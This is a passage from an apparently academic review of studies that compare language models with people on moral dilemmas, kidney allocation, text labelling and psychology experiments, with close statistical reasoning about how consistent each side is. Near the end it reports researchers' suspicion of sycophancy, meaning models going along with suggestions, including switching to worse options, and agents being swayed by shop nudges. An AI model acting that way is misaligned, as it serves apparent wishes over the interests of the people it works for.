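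Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes are not just random noise, because they were more common among people who found a pair difficult, considered more features or deliberated for longer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since pure noise would also reverse close decisions most often. The timing is stronger evidence, because agreement between the models fitted to different sessions fell as the gap between sessions grew, though only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people's views stayed fixed and only noise changed their answers, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart.

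The team then split participants at the median on how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and on how well the models of their successive sessions agreed.

| Answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but from a more complex starting point |
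| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features and kept changing the weights |

A median split produces such groups even if people differ only by degree, so these are not necessarily four kinds of people. The measure of changing weights also adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Predictions give better evidence of real drift. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the team trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. The model's errors became significantly more frequent with time in three of four tests.

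Even a real drift is hard to interpret. People who come to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues say that an AI system meant to follow people's values should reflect a considered change but ignore one caused by fatigue. They conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

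In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14 percent of participants moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma.

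When 241 of these people returned for a third round, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoned changes of mind, because someone who changes their mind for a reason should usually keep the new view. A few reasoned changes could still be hidden among the many that did not last.

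Clayton and colleagues found, using repeated conjoint tasks, that people also change their answers when they have no time to reconsider. Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that for at least 75 years, survey researchers have found that about 25 percent of respondents change their answer when asked the same question twice, even when nothing relevant has changed and they do not remember being asked before.

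If everyone is equally stable, a change rate of 25 percent between two askings implies a stability of about 85 percent, close to the figures for the hard kidney pairs. The 14 percent change rate in the sacrificial dilemmas implies about 92 percent, although people could also move to or from a neutral midpoint on that scale.

The time between repetitions also matters when comparing people with models. A researcher can ask a model the same question 60 times in a few minutes, without changing the model or showing it its earlier answers. A person questioned over two weeks has time to reflect, get tired or form a habit. Repeating the question within one session is closer to how researchers test models, although the person may remember the first answer.

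All of these figures come from hypothetical questions. The kidney studies recruited members of the public online, and doctors or patients with something at stake might be more or less consistent.

### Estimating the effects on one person

Repeating whole questions takes a lot of survey time, and it shows how stable a person's answers are on only a handful of pairs. A conjoint experiment can instead estimate how much each feature matters to each respondent. This is called an individual marginal component effect. For a feature with two values, it is the person's average rating of the profiles with one value minus their average rating of the profiles with the other. The average of these effects over all respondents is the AMCE for ratings, but researchers can also look at how the effects vary across respondents.

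The estimates require a different design from the usual conjoint survey. Each person should rate at least 20 profiles, and preferably about 30, because the estimates can't average over many people. Numerical ratings work better than choices because each rating gives more information. Each feature should have few values, so that everyone sees each value several times. The method assumes that the order of the profiles doesn't matter and that one rating doesn't influence the next.

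Even 30 ratings leave a lot of uncertainty about how much a patient's age affects one person's ratings. Suppose someone rates 15 young and 15 old patients from 0 to 10, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 points because of other features and noise. The standard error of the age effect is 2.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 0.9 points. The effect would have to be nearly 2 points for us to confidently tell it from zero.

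Each person's estimated effect contains its own error, so the estimates vary more than the real effects do. A researcher who ignored this would overstate how much people disagree, and could rely too much on opposing preferences cancelling out to explain why a population effect is small.

### One coder or the majority

Researchers who use models to label texts can likewise compare the model's labels with those of individual people or with the label that most people chose. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did both in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked 13 models to sort them into two categories, for example by whether a text concerned fiscal policy. All three also labelled the same texts themselves, using the same written instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

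Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against individual coders. In the other seven studies, the humans averaged only 0.28 with one another, while the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them.

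When Nakamura and colleagues replaced the individual coders' labels with the label chosen by at least two of the three, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average, even though the models' labels had not changed. Comparing the models' majority vote with individual humans raised alpha by 0.07.

Suppose each text has two possible readings. Each coder independently gives the more common one 80 percent of the time, and a model always gives it. Two coders then match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The model matches a single coder 80 percent of the time and the majority of three coders about 90 percent of the time, because two coders who give the common reading outvote one who doesn't. The model therefore agrees with the coders more than they agree with one another, even though it reads texts no better than a coder usually does.

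To judge the model's 90 percent fairly, we would need to know how often a human who was not one of the three voters matches the majority label. A coder whose own vote helped decide the majority would match it 84 percent of the time, but a fourth coder with the same habits would match it only about 74 percent. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that higher agreement with a majority does not mean greater accuracy, because the minority's reading may be just as defensible.

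Unlike the participants in the kidney studies, the coders labelled each text only once under each set of instructions, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement was choice noise. Some of it came from unclear instructions. When the team rewrote the instructions for one study, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The team repeated the task with seven of the models, running each ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts that divided the human coders, compared with 11 percent of the texts on which they agreed. Gemma 3 27B rarely changed its label on either group, doing so on 2 percent of the divisive texts and 1 percent of the others.

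## Moral dilemmas put to models and to people

Most studies that compare models with people on moral dilemmas collect answers from many people, so we can compare each model's result with what an agent that always chose the majority answer would have produced in the same experiment.

### The Moral Machine, with four models and then with 52

Takemoto's 2023 experiment is now mainly of historical interest because all four models it tested are long out of date. In one of its randomly generated scenarios, a car either drives on and kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red signal, or swerves and kills three passengers, one of them a boy. The model had to say which case was better. Takemoto ran all the models at their default settings and left out answers that chose neither case, which made up about 5 percent of GPT-4's answers and 20 percent of Llama 2's.

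A year later, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the experiment to 52 models, including newer versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It used up to 50,000 scenarios per model, but only 10,000 for many of the newer models and 5,000 for OpenAI's o1. Both papers compared their models with the human AMCEs from the original Moral Machine experiment.

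Neither experiment measures determinism directly, because each used many random scenarios and planned no repeats, but a very large effect does reveal it. GPT-4's AMCE for saving humans over pets was above 0.9, which means it saved the humans in more than 95 percent of the scenarios that set the two against each other, leaving little room for random variation in its choices. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model could be choosing almost at random or following a strict rule about some other feature.

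People's AMCE for humans over pets is about 0.6, which means they saved the humans roughly 80 percent of the time. Their AMCE for saving the larger group is also about 0.6, and GPT-4's is again above 0.9. If most people save the humans and the larger group in nearly every scenario, the majority benchmark for both effects is close to 1.00. Following the majority would then explain both of GPT-4's results, and "uncompromising" would describe any agent that always sides with a majority of about 80 percent.

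GPT-4 also favours women over men by 0.4 and pedestrians over passengers by 0.5, while people favour both groups by only about 0.1. The experiment tests these two preferences differently. One kind of scenario is specifically about gender. If 55 percent of people save the women in each of these scenarios, an agent that follows the majority always saves them, which could easily produce an effect of 0.4. But whether a group is on the road or in the car varies only in the background of scenarios that compare humans with pets, large groups with small ones, or the young with the old.

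A preference for pedestrians worth about 5 votes in 100 can change which side most people take only when the split is close. In the scenarios about species, numbers, age and social status, people split at least 65 to 35 on average, so the preference would seldom change the majority. Only the scenarios about gender and fitness are close enough. If most people sided with the pedestrians in all of those, and location made no difference in the other four, the majority-follower's effect would be 2/6, or about 0.33. This is a rough ceiling because it relies on average splits, but GPT-4's effect of 0.5 is well above it.

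The next table applies the same reasoning to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The estimate for obeying the law is higher than the one for pedestrians because people care enough about the law to overturn some majorities on social status as well.

| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o versions | Majority-follower (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | close to 1 |
| Larger groups | 0.6 | 0.7 | close to 1 |
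| Younger people | 0.5 | 0.2 | close to 1 |
| People crossing lawfully | 0.4 | 0.8 | up to 0.5 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | over 0.5 | up to 0.33 |
| Fitter people | 0.2 | −0.1 | above 0 |

GPT-4o is more extreme than people about pedestrians and the law, but milder about age. An agent that always followed the human majority would show an age effect about twice as large as people's, while GPT-4o's is less than half as large as people's. GPT-4o also slightly favours saving less fit characters, whereas people favour fitter ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured less fit characters much more strongly, with an AMCE of about −0.5, which means they saved the less fit group in about three quarters of the scenarios. They also favoured people of lower social status, with an AMCE of −0.3 against +0.3 for people. Following the human majority would not produce these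 results.

PaLM 2, one of the original four models, had an AMCE of −0.3 for numbers, so it saved the larger group only about 35 percent of the time. A model that followed the majority would almost always have saved it. To find out why, Takemoto asked for reasons in simple scenarios where both groups were pedestrians, the law played no part and the car drove straight on. PaLM 2 often wrote that its choice would kill fewer people when it would in fact kill more. It gave the same reason for saving less fit characters when both groups were the same size. A model's stated reason need not be why it made the choice, but here it suggests that PaLM 2 misread the group sizes. Its answers went against the majority even though it cited the majority's principle of saving more people. All the Gemini models that followed it favoured larger groups.

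Both papers use the Euclidean distance to summarise how close each model is to people. This takes the gap between the model's effect and people's for each feature, squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root. On this measure, an agent that always follows the majority does worse than one that tosses a coin. People's effects on the six main features are about 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The majority-following agent, with an effect of 1 on all six, is at a distance of 1.58 from people, while the coin-tossing agent, with an effect of 0 on all six, is at 1.05.

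One of bin Ahmad and Takemoto's main findings is that larger open models are closer to people than smaller ones. Some of the improvement may come from fewer mistakes like PaLM 2's, but the distance would also fall if a decisive model became more hesitant without changing what it favoured.

Updates to a model did not reliably bring it closer to people. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of −0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians with an effect of +0.7. People lean slightly towards pedestrians, so only the later version leaned the same way. The reversal need not reflect a large change in the model's priorities. When an agent chooses with little randomness and two considerations nearly balance, a small change in their relative weight can reverse almost every choice.

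### How consistent the models were about kidneys

Dickerson and colleagues repeated their scenarios, so their data show how much each model varies. Over 14 choices between kidney patients, they report low shares of dissenting answers for the models, from 0.24 to 6.19 percent. But they counted an answer as dissenting when it differed from the model's own usual choice, which can differ from the choice most people made.

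Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6.19 percent, for example, is how often it gave its less common answer, averaged over the 14 choices. When the patients differed only in how many dependants they had, it usually picked the one with fewer, unlike most people. Those answers don't count towards the 6.19 percent, because they were Claude's more common ones.

An agent that always follows the majority would score zero on this measure, and so would an agent with any other fixed rule. The low figures therefore show that the models are consistent, but not that they agree with people. The human figure of 17.3 percent includes both disagreement and choice noise, and the noise alone affects about 14 percent of an average person's answers on the hardest pairs.

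The way the questions were repeated also favoured the models. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the repeated pairs when they tested people, but Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the same 14 prompts in the same order all 60 times, with its earlier answers from that round still in its context.

As a separate check, the researchers described Patient B before Patient A. Claude 3.5 Haiku then preferred a different patient in five of the 14 choices (36 percent). If the order had varied at random, Claude would have picked each patient about half the time in those five. Even with no other noise, its average stability would then have been about (9 + 5 × 0.5)/14, or 82 percent, instead of the 94 percent implied by the original figure. That 82 percent is slightly below the average person's stability on hard pairs. The same swap changed the preferred patient in only one choice for GPT-4o and in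 none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their consistency doesn't depend much on the order of the patients.

### One feature before all others

In a second experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patient profiles that combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs. Nine models each judged the same pairs 30 times, and the team ranked the profiles by how often they won.

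People and models agreed on the two best and the two worst profiles. In the middle of the ranking, people gave age more weight than drinking, so they ranked a healthy young heavy drinker above a healthy old light drinker. Five of the nine models reversed that order. An agent that always gave the majority's answer would have kept it, so these models give drinking more weight relative to age than people do.

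Some models came close to a lexicographic rule, which decides by one feature and uses the others only to break ties. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash put drinking first, and the two DeepSeek models put age first. The decisive test for an age-first rule compares a young heavy drinker with cancer to a healthy old light drinker, because everything but age favours the older patient. People ranked the older patient higher, but the DeepSeek models ranked the younger one higher.

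The win rates suggest that even DeepSeek-R1 made exceptions to its rule. Under a strict age-first rule, the young heavy drinker with cancer beats all four older patients and loses to the other three young ones, winning 4 of 7 contests, or 57 percent. The healthy old light drinker wins 3 of 7, or 43 percent. Their actual win rates with DeepSeek-R1 were 53 and 47 percent. If the model followed the rule everywhere else, it must have chosen the older patient in about three of every ten contests between these two.

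A model's ranking also depended on whether it could see its earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see them, but put age first, almost as a strict rule, when they judged each pair separately. Their preferences were firm in both cases, so a firm preference under one set of prompts is weak evidence of a fixed priority.

### Choosing the patient most people reject

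The clearest evidence against majority-following comes from dilemmas that Dickerson and colleagues took from the work on human stability. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people, collected over several sessions. Each model answered each question 30 times, with no memory of earlier questions. The models agreed with people when at least nine in ten people gave the same answer, but in several of the contested dilemmas, most models consistently chose the patient that most people had rejected.

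These choices made some sense. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. They also tended not to let other considerations outweigh a patient's serious crimes.

Siding with the minority matters less when the majority is slim. Where people split 53 to 47, a model that always takes the less popular side still agrees with nearly half of them, and a firm member of that minority would give the same answers. But nine people picked at random from such a crowd would probably divide about evenly. Most of the models instead landed on the same side, and in several dilemmas it was the minority's side. This suggests that the models share priorities that differ modestly from the average person's, and that their low noise turns this difference into a near-certain choice. With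 so few dilemmas, it is hard to say how common such reversals are.

Models from 2025 and 2026 also tend to agree with one another where people divide. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better, given two things each had done. In five comparisons, one person had done something extremely virtuous and something slightly wrong, while the other had done two slightly virtuous things. The 25 human participants disagreed about these comparisons, but all ten models rated the same person higher.

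The ratings were Elo scores, which come from chess and are calculated from wins and losses. On average, profiles with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong scored 35 points above those with two minor virtues. Under the standard Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55 percent of the time. Ten models can therefore agree on which profiles rank higher even if each prefers them only slightly. Where the models and people had the same favourite, the agreement could also come from each model choosing what most people choose.

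### The coin that models rarely toss

Dickerson and colleagues also gave people and models a third option in the original 14 choices, flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the scenarios. Most models almost never did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, still did so much less often than people did. To test whether the wording explained this, the team replaced the coin with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The models still rarely took the third option.

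An agent that always gives the most common human answer would behave in the same way, so this result is not strong evidence that models are unusually decisive. Suppose that in every scenario 45 percent of people choose one patient, 30 percent choose the other and 25 percent flip the coin. The agent would never flip the coin, although people flip it a quarter of the time. As long as flipping the coin is not the most common human answer in any scenario, a model that never does so gives us no evidence of anything beyond determinism.

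As with the 70/30 split, the overall human rate doesn't show how often each person flips the coin. A model that never flips behaves like most individuals if a quarter of people always flip, but it differs from everyone if each person flips a quarter of the time. An existing dataset of 132 people who each made 40 such choices could help settle this, because it shows how many of them never used the coin.

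### Robots deciding whom to help first

Ng and Kasneci adapted the Moral Machine's questions to settings where nobody has to die. A robot must decide whom to help first, for example three residents with dementia or one, a child or a grandparent, a chief executive or a homeless patient. They wrote nine such scenarios and put them to four models, using four kinds of prompt, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish versions for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They collected 100 answers for each of the 576 combinations of model, scenario, country and prompt, for a total of 57,600 choices.

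All 100 answers were the same in 52.4 percent of the combinations. The rate ranged from 32.6 percent for Mistral Large to 63.9 percent for GPT-4o, and it also varied by question. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 100 times in 87.5 percent of its combinations when the choice was between many people and few, but in 43.8 percent when it was between young and old.

A hundred identical answers don't prove that the model would never give the other one, especially because Ng and Kasneci set the temperature to 0.7, which favours the likelier answer. A model that answers straight away and picks an option 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it about 98.5 percent of the time at 0.7. Its chance of giving 100 identical answers would rise from less than 1 percent to about 23 percent. Full determinism also varied with the prompt, falling from 59 percent of combinations with the plainest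 prompt to 27 percent when the prompt named the country and asked the model to reason step by step.

The human side consists of one score per country for each type of dilemma, and it is easy to mistake these scores for shares of people. They come from the formula

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE),

where the lowest and highest are taken over 117 countries. On saving the many, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the lowest AMCE is 0.35 and the highest 0.65. Japan's AMCE is then 0.35, so about 68 percent of Japanese choices save the larger group. The American AMCE is 0.35 + 0.68 × 0.30, or about 0.55, which means about 78 percent. A model that helps the larger group every time would be 32 points from the Japanese share and 22 from the American one. Subtracting the scores from 1 would give gaps of 100 and 32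 points, which mean nothing.

Ng and Kasneci avoid this mistake by testing only the order of the countries. They count the pairs of countries the model puts in the right order, subtract the pairs it puts in the wrong order, and divide by the total number of pairs, including ties. The overall result was 0.086, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relation.

An agent that followed each country's majority would also fail this test. In the Moral Machine data, all four countries lean towards the many, the young and those of higher status, and differ only in how strongly. The agent would therefore give the same answer everywhere, every pair of countries would tie, and its score would be exactly 0. Much of the data fits this pattern. In 163 combinations the model's answers did not track the differences between countries, and in 143 of those it chose the many, the young or the higher-status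 person every time. Ng and Kasneci reasonably call this a failure to reflect cultural differences, but it doesn't show that the models disagree with any country's majority.

Other results are harder to explain as the model following the majority. In at least 158 of the 576 combinations, the model chose the few, the old or the lower-status person more than half the time. But the human scores come from dilemmas about car crashes, and nobody asked people about the robots. Most people might well put a homeless patient's rehabilitation before a chief executive's, whatever they think a car should do.

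Comparing the models with one another avoids this problem. For American status dilemmas in English, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3 percent of the time on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90 percent of the time. Whatever Americans would choose, at least one of these models consistently makes a choice that most of them would reject, unless they are so evenly divided that there is hardly a majority to follow.

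A flaw in the design could affect the rates of determinism. The many, the young and the higher-status person were always option A, so a model biased towards answering A would appear to favour them. This bias can't explain the 64 of the 302 fully deterministic combinations that went to option B, but in the other 238 the study can't distinguish it from a preference about people.

### Decisive answers with ordinary context effects

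Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond when a dilemma's details change. In one of their 302 basic scenarios, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family. For each version, the researchers estimated the probability that a model breaks the moral rule, here the rule against killing.

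They asked every question 60 times at a temperature of 1, using three wordings, both orders of the two actions and ten repetitions of each combination. A model that always chose whichever action came first would get a probability of one half, so a probability near 0 or 1 means the model chose the same action across wordings and orders. This is a stricter test of decisiveness than repeating one fixed prompt.

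Most models passed it in most scenarios. Their probabilities of breaking the rule peaked near 0 and near 1, with few scenarios in between, and the peaks were sharper in newer and larger models. The probability was between 40 and 60 percent in 17 percent of scenarios for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), but in only 6.5 percent for models with more than 100 billion.

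For comparison, the researchers surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and pooled their answers as if they came from a single respondent. In 60 percent of these scenarios, between 30 and 70 percent of people chose to break the rule. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models, no more than 20 percent of the scenarios fell in that range. Models that always chose the majority's answer would produce this contrast. Each participant saw only one version of each scenario, so we don't know how decisive any individual was.

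Pooling also affects the study's agreement score. For each scenario, the score classes people's answers and a model's answers as breaking the rule, keeping it, or ambiguous, meaning that between 40 and 60 percent favor breaking it. The best model agreed with people on 65 percent of the scenarios, but even a model that always sided decisively with the majority would count as disagreeing wherever people's answers were ambiguous.

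The changes of context, however, did not have a larger effect on models than on people. Adding one of the three details made people 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule, on average. Most of the average effects on models were between 5 and 15 points. As with small nudges to a set of proposals, a decisive agent's answers can change sharply in some dilemmas while its average change stays similar to people's.

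A model that always followed the human majority would have shifted by roughly 15 points, if the 60 percent of survey scenarios in the middle range were spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent support for breaking the rule. A 10-point shift in support would then carry those between 40 and 50 percent past the halfway mark, which is a quarter of the middle range, or 15 percent of all the scenarios. Most of the models shifted less than that. One reason may be that they started further from the halfway mark, since 19 of the 22 leaned towards keeping the rule in the typical scenario, while people in the survey chose to break it 57 percent of the time. The survey covered only 20 of the scenarios, so the two starting points are not strictly comparable.

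Sauter and Schirmer also report that most models responded most strongly to added consequences, whereas people responded most strongly when the victims were family or friends. Majority-following does not obviously explain this difference, but the human evidence for it is weak. Among people, the effect of closeness was 12 points (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 19) and the effect of consequences was 8 points (4 to 13), so the intervals overlap. The survey also told participants to go with their first intuition, which may have led them to favour family rather than calculate outcomes.

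## Experiments on persuasion, bias and psychology that report enlarged effects

Many psychology experiments show one group of people a text, show another group a slightly altered version, and measure how much their answers differ. When researchers run these experiments on language models, they often find larger differences than people show. An agent that always gives the majority's answer would also show a larger difference, but only where the alteration moves the share of people choosing an answer across 50%. We therefore need to know the human shares to judge the models' results.

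### Answers with almost no spread

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which psychologists reran published experiments with new participants. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave the same answer nearly every time to questions about politics, economic preferences, judgement and moral philosophy. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model treated matters of opinion as if they had one right answer. The model reproduced the original result in three of the other eight studies.

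Identical answers are hard to analyse because their standard deviation is zero, and a standardised effect divides by the standard deviation. If the model always answers 5 under both versions of a question, the calculation is 0/0. If it always answers 5 under one version and 6 under the other, the effect is infinite. A model that always gives the majority answer can produce either result, depending on whether the new wording changes the majority. A list of experiments that found enlarged effects will leave out the cases where the effect disappeared.

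GPT-3.5 identified as a political conservative 99.6 percent of the time, but when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, it identified as a liberal 99.3 percent of the time. The majority of any human population would be unlikely to reverse its politics in this way, so the model was not simply giving the majority's answers. Most of its other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

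In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. The models tended to exaggerate effects found in people, which the team attributed partly to the smaller variance of the models' answers. They had raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 because its answers varied so little in preliminary tests.

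Almeida and colleagues compare a model's repeated answers to the answers of different people in one population. The smaller variance of the model's answers would by itself enlarge a standardised effect, as with the half-point shift on a rating scale.

### A replication of 156 experiments

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. They did worse on studies about race, gender and ethics. The models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones.

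The team measured size with Fisher's z, which is a rescaled correlation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

where r is the correlation between the version a participant saw and the answer they gave. Like a standardised effect, z grows when answers are less spread out. For the same half-point shift and two groups of equal size, z is 0.17 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.41, or 2.4 times as large, if the standard deviation is 0.6. The models' results would therefore need no larger shifts than people's if their answers were spread only a third to a half as widely. Cui and colleagues do report narrower confidence intervals for the models, which fits this explanation, but a ratio of z values can't tell us how much of the difference comes from spread and how much from larger shifts.

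The models also produced statistically significant results 68 to 83 percent of the time in studies where the original researchers had found no effect. Less spread in the answers could explain part of this as well. With 100 answers in each group, a difference of 0.1 points is about half a standard error if the standard deviation is 1.5, which is far from significant. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant.

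But low noise can't create an effect where there is none. If an alteration didn't change a model's average answer, chance would produce a significant result in only about 5 percent of studies, however consistent the model was. So in most of these studies, the models did respond to the alteration. People may respond to some of the same alterations, but too weakly for the original experiment to detect.

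An agent that always gives the majority answer would not produce so many positive results on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the alteration raises human support by 3 points, too little for a typical study to detect, and starting support is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The majority answer would then change on only 3 percent of questions. To reach 68 percent, researchers would have needed to pick questions on which people were almost evenly divided.

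Other attempts have found much less agreement between models and people. Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* describes a pilot that repeated Many Labs 2 studies with several models. Prompted directly, the models matched the human replications in direction and significance in only 7.7 percent of studies. The rate was 37.5 percent when the team gave the models personas, which also made their answers more varied.

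### Inaction and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two biases that need different explanations. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. The other is a tendency to answer "no" regardless of what "no" means.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers first gave 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing, to 285 Americans and four models. People often prefer inaction, but the models preferred it more strongly. Majority-following could explain the difference. If 60 percent of people would leave a legal practice legal, and 60 percent would also leave it banned if it were already banned, people favour inaction by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. An agent that follows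 the majority leaves things as they are in both cases and scores 1.00.

The bias towards "no" is different. Suppose that 40 percent of people would report a colleague's misconduct and 60 percent would keep quiet, however the researcher words the question.

| Question | People | Majority-follower | Agent that always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you report it? | 40% yes | No (keeps quiet) | No (keeps quiet) |
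| Would you keep quiet? | 60% yes | Yes (keeps quiet) | No (reports it) |

The majority-follower says "no" once and "yes" once, so it has no bias towards either word. The agent that always says "no" contradicts itself, and one of its two answers matches the minority.

Dolan notes that wording influenced people's answers somewhat. If a dilemma splits people 51 to 49, a small influence can reverse the majority. But following the majority would produce a consistent bias towards "no" only if these reversals occurred in many dilemmas and nearly always in the same direction, and the people in the study showed no such tendency on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was an exception and did not lean towards "no".

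Even the omission bias can't come entirely from following the majority. In a later study, the team used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate. People showed neither bias in these cases, but the models showed both. Since people had no general preference for inaction, a model that simply followed the majority would be unlikely to favour it.

A comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that the biases came from chatbot training. The version trained for use as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither.

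### Nudges in a game of hidden prizes

A nudge steers people towards one option by changing how the options are presented, without ruling out the others. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested several nudges on eight models with a game that earlier researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, but the player can spend points to reveal some of them before choosing.

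In one version, the game offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51 percent of the time when it wasn't marked as the default and 88 percent of the time when it was. When it was marked, the models ended up with it between 89 percent and 100 percent of the time, with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini at 100 percent. If most people take the default in nearly every game, an agent that follows the majority takes it every time, so this result is not evidence that the models are more susceptible to defaults than people are.

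The human data could also show how unusual the models are compared with individual people. Each person played 32 scored games, half of them with a default, so researchers could count how many people took every default and were therefore just as "hypersensitive" as GPT-4o.

Suggestions are a better test, because only a minority of people followed them. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people chose it 37 percent of the time, while the models chose it between 62 percent (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99 percent (Claude 3 Haiku) of the time. But there were six baskets. If people's other choices were spread evenly over the remaining five, each would get about 13 percent, and the suggested basket would still be the most popular. An agent that always made the most common choice would then take every suggestion.

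That explanation works less well for suggestions that came after the player had chosen, when the game revealed an extra basket and recommended it. The choice was then mostly between keeping the first basket and switching to the new one. People took the new basket 34 percent of the time, so a model that followed the majority would usually ignore it, but five of the eight models took it significantly more often than people did. Cherep and colleagues also found models switching to the suggested basket when it was worse than the one they had picked.

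People took 34 percent of late suggestions on average, but a majority may have taken them in some games. That could be true of at most 68 percent of games, because 50 percent support in 68 percent of games already gives an average of 34 percent. A model that took late suggestions in more than 68 percent of games would have to go against the human majority in some of them. Two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini, were less easily persuaded than people, taking 13 and 15 percent of late suggestions.

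The researchers suspect that part of the cause is sycophancy, a tendency learned from human feedback to go along with whatever a user seems to want. That would explain why a model follows a suggestion that most people ignore, but not the results of another nudge, which made it cheaper to reveal one row of the table. People started with that row 81 percent of the time. Most of the models did so less often, although an agent that followed the majority would have done so more often.

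### Nudges in a grocery shop

More recent models respond strongly to nudges too. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online store, using six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent bought six groceries, choosing between two products each time. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about 50 percent of the time. When the shop labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 percent of the time, or 98 percent with extended reasoning. When the shop preselected it, they kept it 92 percent of the time, or 86 percent with extended reasoning.

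The team made each product the target for half of the agents, so an agent that always bought the same brand of milk would score 50 percent on average. The 50 percent therefore doesn't show that the agents were undecided. If they had such fixed preferences, the label must have overturned 94 percent of the choices that went against it to raise the average to 97 percent.

Halimeh and colleagues copied the shop from *Who can be nudged?*, a German experiment by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, and concluded that the agents were more responsive than the experiment's human participants. In the first of the two German studies, a typical person had an estimated chance of about 62 percent of choosing the target product when it was preselected and 58 percent when it had the best customer recommendations. In the second, the figures were about 61 and 62 percent.

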